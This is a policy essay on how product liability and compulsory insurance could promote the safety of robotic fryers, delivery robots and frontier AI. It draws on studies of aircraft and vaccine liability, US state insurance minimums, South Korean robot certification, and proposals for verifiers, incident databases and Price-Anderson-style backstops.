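A restaurant that expects the fryer's manufacturer to pay for a fire has less reason to prevent one. Suppose extra hood cleaning costs $3,000 a year and prevents an average of $5,000 a year in fire damage. A restaurant that bears the whole loss will pay for the cleaning. If it expects to recover 80% of any loss from the manufacturer, the cleaning saves it only $1,000, so it skips the cleaning. Most US states reduce compensation when the claimant was careless, which restores some of the incentive if the manufacturer can prove that the hood was dirty.

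The comparison is less direct for injuries to staff, because the pilots bore the consequences of their own crashes, while the cook who gets burned usually isn't the person who decides how often to clean the hood or whether to train the staff. Ending the cook's right to sue the manufacturer would still give the restaurant's workers' compensation insurer more reason to check how staff work, because it could no longer recover its payments from the manufacturer. But the cook would lose any compensation for pain and suffering.

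The study also can't show how ending liability affects a manufacturer's care, because the planes had already been designed. But a robot's manufacturer can change its software every month. Ending liability after a set number of years might make restaurants more careful, but it would also weaken the manufacturer's reason to test updates. The EU's rule that manufacturers remain responsible for updates under their control avoids this problem. Helland and Tabarrok warn against applying their result too widely, since aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have plenty of safety information.

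Liability can also lead people to keep old machines. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimate that aircraft makers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new small planes by 90%. Pilots kept flying older planes, and this raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% from 1981 to 2000. Blaming liability for the entire fall in sales seems too strong, because there was also a deep recession in the early 1980s. Nobody has yet shown that robotic fryers are safer than human cooks, but if they are, a liability premium that doubled their price could have a similar effect.

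### Does product liability make manufacturers more careful?

Shavell himself doubts that product liability is worth its cost for many common products. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) points out that manufacturers would have reasons to make safe products without it, because customers avoid products that hurt people and regulators ban or recall some of them. Liability improves safety only if it makes manufacturers do more than they would under these pressures alone.

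A car maker may fit a system that prevents skids because buyers want it, in which case the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make the car any safer. But buyers may not understand the value of a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones, and regulators may not require one. The threat of a lawsuit could then persuade the manufacturer to add the shield, if a court would recognise its value.

Polinsky and Shavell rely on studies of three products during a period when lawsuits increased enormously.

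| Product | Growth in liability | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Manufacturers' costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rates kept falling, but more slowly than before |
| Cars | Liability expanded between 1950 and 1988 | No detectable effect on deaths |
| Diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine | Lawsuits rose from 2 a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87 | The vaccine stayed essentially the same |

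In his car study, John Graham also examined five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode in a collision. He concluded that customers and regulators would eventually have forced each improvement without lawsuits, but that liability may have brought some sooner. That concession is significant because people can die before damage to its reputation pushes a manufacturer to act.

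Nationwide statistics could easily miss a worthwhile effect. Suppose defects cause 5% of road deaths and liability prevents a fifth of those. Deaths would fall by 1%, or about 400 a year in a country with 40,000 road deaths, and ordinary changes in traffic and weather could hide a drop of that size. Polinsky and Shavell admit that a small effect might not show up. They argue that a small benefit isn't enough, because victims and manufacturers together spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that victims receive. If victims of a product received $10 million a year, liability would have to bring more than $10 million a year in benefits to cover the legal costs.

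Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, call this evidence "surprisingly scant". They think Polinsky and Shavell trust markets and regulators too much, and doubt that any area of law could survive if it had to prove its value in this way. They also argue that a person wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its manufacturer accountable, even if the lawsuit doesn't make the next product safer.

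In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, their reply to Goldberg and Zipursky, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) deny wanting to abolish liability for all widely sold products. They object that Goldberg and Zipursky ignore legal costs and cite no study showing that product liability reduced accident rates. Both objections are fair, but the lack of such a study doesn't prove that liability has no effect. Aircraft, cars and vaccines are also among the most closely regulated products in the world, so liability would have the least room to improve their safety.

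Few people buy robotic fryers, and Polinsky and Shavell expect liability to be more useful for such products because the press, customers and regulators pay less attention to them. They also think the case for liability is stronger when the victim is a stranger to the company rather than its customer. The cook, the diner and a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi are all strangers in this sense. The case is weaker for the taxi's passengers, who hear far more about the company's accidents and can switch to another.

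A more serious worry for robots is that courts may be harder on new dangers than on familiar ones. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* warns that liability may discourage companies from introducing a product that is safer than the one it replaces but creates new risks. If a robotic fryer prevented ten burns a year and caused two, the two people it burned could sue its manufacturer, but the ten cooks it protected wouldn't know to testify because they wouldn't know they had avoided a burn.

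## What could governments do to make insurance a stronger force for safety?

A restaurant can usually run a robotic fryer without insuring against injuries from the machine, and an insurer that does cover the fryer has few past claims to learn from. Governments could make this insurance compulsory, collect accident reports in one place, reward certification or help pay for the largest losses. Most detailed proposals concern AI software, particularly frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

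| Proposal | Obstacle it addresses | Precedent | Written mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Firms with few assets buy too little cover | Car insurance | Delivery robots and, separately, frontier AI |
| Licensed verifiers | Insurers can't tell which products are safe | OSHA's recognised laboratories | Frontier AI and other AI software |
| A shared incident database | Each insurer sees too few accidents | Aviation's near-miss reports | AI in general |
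| Liability protection for certified products | Certification costs money and earns little | A 2002 US law on antiterrorism technology | AI in general |
| A government backstop | Private insurers avoid the largest losses | The Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power | Frontier AI |

### Delivery robots already need insurance

Several US states let small delivery robots use sidewalks if the operator has general liability insurance. The minimum is $100,000 under Arizona Statutes, $250,000 under Georgia Statutes (2022) and $500,000 under Iowa Code's *Insurance* (2021). Four other states also require $100,000 but apply it differently. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Insurance* (2020) applies it to each claim, and Pennsylvania Statutes' *Insurance and liability* applies it to each incident. Arkansas Statutes' *Insurance requirement* requires a policy for each robot, while the law published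 by the Florida Senate sets one amount for an owner's combined operations.

These differences matter most when many robots fail together. Suppose a bad update makes ten robots in a fleet of 500 each injure one person, and each injury costs $100,000. The table shows how much of the $1 million total a policy at the legal minimum would pay if it has no separate yearly limit.

| State | Minimum cover | Payment towards the $1 million |
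|---|---|---|
| Florida | $100,000 for all the owner's robots together | $100,000 |
| Arizona | $100,000 | $100,000 if the limit covers the fleet, $1 million if it applies to each robot |
| Pennsylvania | $100,000 per incident | $100,000 if the update counts as one incident, otherwise $1 million |
| Georgia | $250,000 | $250,000 or $1 million, as in Arizona |
| Iowa | $500,000 | $500,000 or $1 million, as in Arizona |
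| North Carolina | $100,000 per claim | $1 million |
| Arkansas | $100,000, with a policy for each robot | $1 million |

As with driverless taxis, a low insurance minimum gives insurers little reason to prevent severe injuries. Suppose a robot has a 0.2% chance each year of knocking someone down and causing a $400,000 injury. A better sensor would cost $300 a year and halve that chance, preventing $400 of harm a year on average. If the operator has only the minimum cover and almost no other assets, the sensor would save the insurer $100 a year in Arizona, $250 in Georgia and $400 in Iowa. Only the Iowa insurer could offer a discount big enough to pay for the sensor. In Arizona, an injury would also leave the victim with $300,000 of uncompensated harm.

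The seven insurance clauses set an amount of cover and leave any checking to the insurer. They also require cover for damage from the robot's operation, so a policy that excluded AI probably wouldn't comply. A restaurant that buys insurance voluntarily could end up with such a policy. CSIS wants regulators to set a deadline for insurers to declare, for each type of policy, whether they cover AI. In 2019, Lloyd's of London began requiring similar declarations about cyber losses. Some insurers would respond by adding exclusions, but the restaurant would at least know about them before it had a loss.

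### South Korea requires a test as well

Since 17 November 2023, South Korea has allowed outdoor robots on sidewalks and required businesses that use them to have insurance, according to The Korea Times' *Delivery, patrol robots roam sidewalks alongside humans* (2023). The robots also need a safety certificate, which is available to machines that weigh up to 500 kg and travel at up to 15 km/h, Shin and Jeong report in *Robots can now legally roam Korea's sidewalks*. At 15 km/h, a 500 kg robot has about seven times the kinetic energy of a 70 kg person running at the same speed.

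A robot must pass all 16 parts of the test, including speed control, emergency stops, obstacle detection and crossing the road, according to Asia Economy's *Newbility Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots*. Manufacturers are still using the scheme. Hyundai's MobED Pro was certified in June 2026, though it is not allowed to use pedestrian crossings, as Shin (2026) reports in *HyundaiMotor’s Robot Hits the Streets*.

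The certificate probably does more for safety than the insurance. The government asked a robot industry association to help introduce affordable policies, and manufacturers have more reason to want a cheap policy than a demanding one. An earlier policy, arranged by the robot maker Newbility with DB Insurance in 2022, covered up to 180 million won (about $125,000) for injuries and 1 billion won for property damage. The two companies also planned to collect and analyse accident data, according to Kim's *Newbility Partners with DB Insurance for Autonomous Driving Robot Insurance Collaboration*. The data could eventually help the insurer price safer robots differently.

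The European Parliament has twice called for broader insurance requirements. In 2017 it asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund for victims whom no policy covered. In 2020 it proposed that operators of high-risk AI systems be strictly liable and carry enough insurance to cover that liability. Victims of one accident could have received up to €2 million in total for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage, far more than most of the American minimums. An official list would have determined whether a robotic fryer counted as high-risk. In its 2022 proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, the Commission promised only to reconsider compulsory insurance years later.

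### Who should check the product?

Compulsory insurance could also give someone a reason to examine the product properly. A rival plan relies on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the government licenses to check AI systems. The government decides what level of safety it wants, and the verifiers work out how to test for it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest AI developers to hire these verifiers.

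Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that developers would choose and pay the organisations that judge them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold mortgage-backed securities could shop around for a lenient credit-rating agency, and he expects AI developers to do the same. He would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer that judges the risk also pays if its judgment is wrong.

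Suppose a verifier earns $50,000 a year for certifying 100 fryers and misses a defect that gives each one an extra 1% yearly chance of a $1 million fire. On average, the defect causes $1 million of damage a year. The verifier may lose some reputation, but an insurer that fully covers the fryers expects to lose the whole $1 million, or only $100,000 if its policies pay at most $100,000 per fire. Weil's argument therefore depends on a high minimum for required coverage.

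A government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers. But Weil argues that it would then need the technical knowledge it was relying on verifiers to provide. Under his plan, the government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers can pay.

CSIS defends the verifiers in a paper funded by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea. CSIS points out that verifiers would need a public licence, while nobody supervised the rating agencies in this way. Bills in Connecticut and Ohio also prohibited verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check or working for them. These safeguards help, but they don't stop a verifier from wanting repeat business from those companies. CSIS's better argument is that an insurer relying on a verifier still has its own money at risk and can ignore a certificate it doesn't trust.

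For physical machines, the choice is less stark because manufacturers already pay laboratories recognised by OSHA to check electrical equipment. Weil thinks this arrangement works for UL because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they want rigorous tests. That is true of a toaster, but not of a commercial fryer, which the restaurant owner buys and which is more likely to burn the cook.

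Governments could combine the two plans by letting the insurer choose the laboratory. Weil would allow an insurer to hire an outside firm to do the testing. This wouldn't guarantee a thorough test. Cyber insurers mostly sent questionnaires even though their own money was at stake, and Weil accepts that bearing the risk is necessary for good checking but not enough.

Weil's proposal for handling frequent updates to frontier AI also suits robots. The policy would cover a company's operations for a year instead of covering one version of the model. Ordinary updates would stay covered, while a major change would require a new assessment. For a robotic fryer, a new method of controlling the arm would probably count as major, but learning to recognise another brand of fries would not.

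### A narrow requirement or a broad one?

Trout compares two ways to require AI developers to buy insurance. The first, which is broad but shallow, would require many developers and deployers to carry around $100 million of cover. Insurers could exclude catastrophes, and a large company could use its own captive insurer. Trout expects this to achieve little, because insurers would spread their attention over many customers and wait for claims before working out what to charge.

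Trout prefers to require a few leading developers to carry $2 billion or more of cover for specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies from captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, wouldn't count. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. Trout expects private insurers to refuse to provide more than about $500 million of cover.

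The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual. If they didn't, it could force insurers into a joint underwriting association, a pool that shares a risk none of them wants to take alone. Both models exist in nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and uses the results to set premiums.

The delivery-robot laws resemble Trout's broad version, but with much smaller amounts. A narrow version for robots could apply to manufacturers with large fleets and cover only failures that affect many machines at once, leaving single accidents to ordinary insurers. This fits Trout's finding that insurance adds less for small risks, although small restaurants may be an exception.

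A compulsory policy also removes one reason for insurers to neglect safety research, because customers who become safer can't then drop their cover.

### What compulsory insurance costs small firms

A start-up with 14 fryers can't spread the cost of an insurer's assessment over thousands of machines, as a large manufacturer can. Kai Zenner, who works for the European Parliament member Axel Voss, warns in Tech Policy Press that small European companies could lose out if insurers lead on AI safety. Most of them use AI that others developed, and may give it up if insurance is too expensive or unavailable.

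It can be good for safety when a requirement to carry insurance or a bond pushes some firms out of the market. When Texas required oil producers to have bonds, small producers left in large numbers and abandoned fewer unplugged wells. But a young robot company could be careful and still fail to find an insurer because nobody has data on its machine. Weil and colleagues point out that insurance lets firms take on AI projects when they are too small to bear the risk themselves, but a requirement helps such firms only if insurers will sell them a policy.

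Trout suggests that the required cover could grow with a company's activity. For robots, that suits failures that affect a whole fleet but not single accidents, because one fryer can burn down a building whether its maker is large or small. A legislature could therefore require, for example, $1 million of cover for each accident plus $20,000 for every robot that runs the same software. A company with 14 robots would need $1.28 million of cover, and one with 10,000 would need $201 million.

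### A shared record of accidents

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year, many about near misses. NASA removes identifying details, and people who report get limited protection from penalties. CSIS proposes a similar voluntary database for AI at NIST, the US standards agency. It also proposes requiring companies to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, which would probably need a new law.

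This proposal has unusually wide support. A group of 37 authors from insurers, AI companies and research bodies recommended a voluntary database in July 2026, and the Brussels think tank Bruegel has suggested a public registry for the EU. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurance will make AI safer, also want the data, but they think regulators should require it.

Pooling data would let insurers learn much sooner whether a robot's safety features work. An insurer that covers 200 robotic fryers would take 23 years to collect the roughly 4,600 fryer-years of data it needs to confirm that a second sensor works. Ten such insurers could do it together in a little over two years.

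The aviation model would need several changes, though. A restaurant fire falls outside the compulsory part of CSIS's plan. Removing names wouldn't hide the manufacturer, because readers could guess who made a burger chain's robotic fryer. If NIST also removed the model and software version, insurers couldn't use the report. The full records would have to stay with a trusted body that publishes only totals and warnings.

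CSIS expects actuaries to estimate accident rates once enough reports arrive, but for that, manufacturers would also have to file the number of robots in use and the hours they worked. A database for robots might include these fields:

| Field | What an insurer could learn |
|---|---|
| Robot model and the supplier of its AI | Whether several brands share a fault |
| Software version and date of the last update | Whether accidents increased after an update |
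| Task, load and speed | Which jobs are the most dangerous |
| Who was nearby and what they were doing | Whether most injuries happen during cleaning or repairs |
| Sensor data, stops and staff overrides just before the event | What caused the accident |
| Guards, cut-offs and other protection fitted | Which precautions work |
| Injuries, damage and cost, or a near miss | How much to charge |
| Robots in use and hours worked each month | How often accidents happen |

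CSIS also wants a law to keep the compulsory reports out of lawsuits. Companies would report more openly, but a cook burned by a robot might lose evidence. A narrower law could protect the report itself while leaving the robot's log available to the court. CSIS argues that publishing AI incidents helps attackers less than publishing software flaws does. That seems right when steam fogs a camera, but not when a robot accepts a false command from the internet. Such a report could be kept out of the public database until the manufacturer fixes the flaw.

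### Protection from lawsuits for certified machines

Manufacturers may not pay for a demanding test if nobody rewards them for passing it. Some states have considered rewarding them with protection from liability. Under an Ohio bill, which was still in committee in August 2026, courts would presume that the developer of a verified product isn't liable for the kinds of harm the verifier checked. An injured person could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, a serious misstatement to the verifier, or the concealment of a serious risk discovered later. A California bill would also have offered protection, but it failed this session.

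Connecticut has passed a milder version. From July 2027, the state will license up to five verifiers in a pilot program, and their findings will count as evidence in court without deciding the case. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent.

Weil objects that legal protection gives manufacturers a reason to meet the standard but removes their broader reason to reduce risk. Suppose a certificate requires a splash guard, which costs $1,000 a year per fryer and prevents $3,000 of harm, but not the burner sensor, which costs $6,000 and prevents $10,000. A manufacturer that pays for all the harm will fit both. If the certificate protects it from every claim, it will fit only the guard. Its insurer will have no reason to object, because it won't expect to pay for fires either.

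Protecting manufacturers from lawsuits if they meet a safety standard would do some good where a manufacturer had so few assets, or lawsuits were so unlikely to succeed, that it would otherwise install neither safeguard. It might also make restaurants more careful, as pilots seem to have become once they could no longer sue the makers of old planes. But it works well only if the standard covers the important dangers, and current robot standards barely address the learned model. Protection would be especially risky if a certificate stayed valid after an update the verifier had never seen.

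Governments could reward certification without weakening liability. CSIS suggests that California's insurance commissioner encourage insurers to lower premiums, or restore cover, for AI systems that pass a recognised test. A manufacturer would still gain by adding the sensor, provided the insurer cut the premium further for it. The commissioner could do this without a new law. However, if certified machines didn't have fewer accidents, insurers would have to charge other customers more to pay for the discount.

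### Who pays if a whole fleet fails?

Private insurers wouldn't cover commercial nuclear power on their own in the 1950s, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each large nuclear plant now buys about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. The act caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress decides how to compensate any remaining victims.

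Weil likes the middle layer because it gives each company a stake in how careful its rivals are. CSIS would use the same layers for frontier AI, and mentions one possible version with about $500 million of private cover per company and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. CSIS prefers this to the US terrorism insurance programme, in which the government shares the largest losses with insurers. The July 2026 group report warns that the programme works as a subsidy and has encouraged moral hazard. A cap on liability has a similar drawback because it gives a company less reason to prevent damage above the cap.

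Private insurers can cover ordinary robot accidents without any of this. They handle $1 million kitchen fires every week, and a fault in all 14 of Miso's fryers might cost $14 million. The earlier example of 2,000 kitchen fires would cause $2 billion in damage, which is small compared with the more than $100 billion a year that natural disasters have recently cost private insurers. Insurers have enough money for a robot failure of that size, but may be unwilling to risk it on software they don't understand.

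A government backstop becomes more plausible with millions of robots. If a bad update reached a million household humanoids and 1% of them caused a $500,000 injury, the damage would be $5 billion. The total could be several times higher if several manufacturers used the same AI model. Before offering a backstop, a government could require manufacturers to send each update to a small share of their robots first. That would cost much less than paying for the damage and might prevent it.

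The nuclear scheme fits robots better than chatbots in one respect. CSIS points out that nuclear accidents happen at a small number of known sites, while AI software runs inside countless businesses. A robot manufacturer can at least count its connected robots and usually knows where they are. But the scheme relies on operators being able to pay after an accident. A robot start-up might go bankrupt before it paid its share of the cost of a competitor's accident, so a robot pool would need to collect some of the money in advance.

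For losses too big to insure, Weil also proposes punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that almost happened. This could make a manufacturer take a dangerous update seriously even if it injured only one person. But it would also give manufacturers a strong reason to hide near misses, and the shared database depends on those reports.

### Rules that nobody voted for

An insurer that sets safety conditions for a whole industry is making rules, and the public can't vote it out. CSIS acknowledges this worry in its own proposal. The worry arises because insurers need only consider the losses they pay for. An insurer might require cameras to record kitchen staff all day because the recordings help it fight claims, and the staff would lose privacy without having a say. Zenner makes a related argument about Europe, that insurers can help with AI safety but can't replace EU-wide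 regulation.

CSIS replies that legislation often fails to pass or is out of date when it does. That argument applies better to frontier AI than to kitchens, which already have fire codes and workplace rules. Governments could also make insurers more accountable by publishing their conditions. Many US insurers already file their policy wordings and prices with state regulators. Weil would go further and make insurers disclose their risk assessments and accept liability for false ones. Disclosure would help manufacturers, but it would also let an insurer's competitors copy its research.

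Another objection is that insurance could displace direct regulation. If a legislature thinks insurers are overseeing robot safety, it may not hire inspectors who understand learned models, and it will then have no experts to turn to if insurers do the job badly. Trout takes this seriously but argues that private and public rules can support each other. Insurers may try harder when they expect the government to step in, and they tested and promoted airbags before the government required them. Insurers could likewise require staged updates from their customers first, and if these kept failures from spreading, a legislature could extend the requirement to manufacturers that insure themselves.
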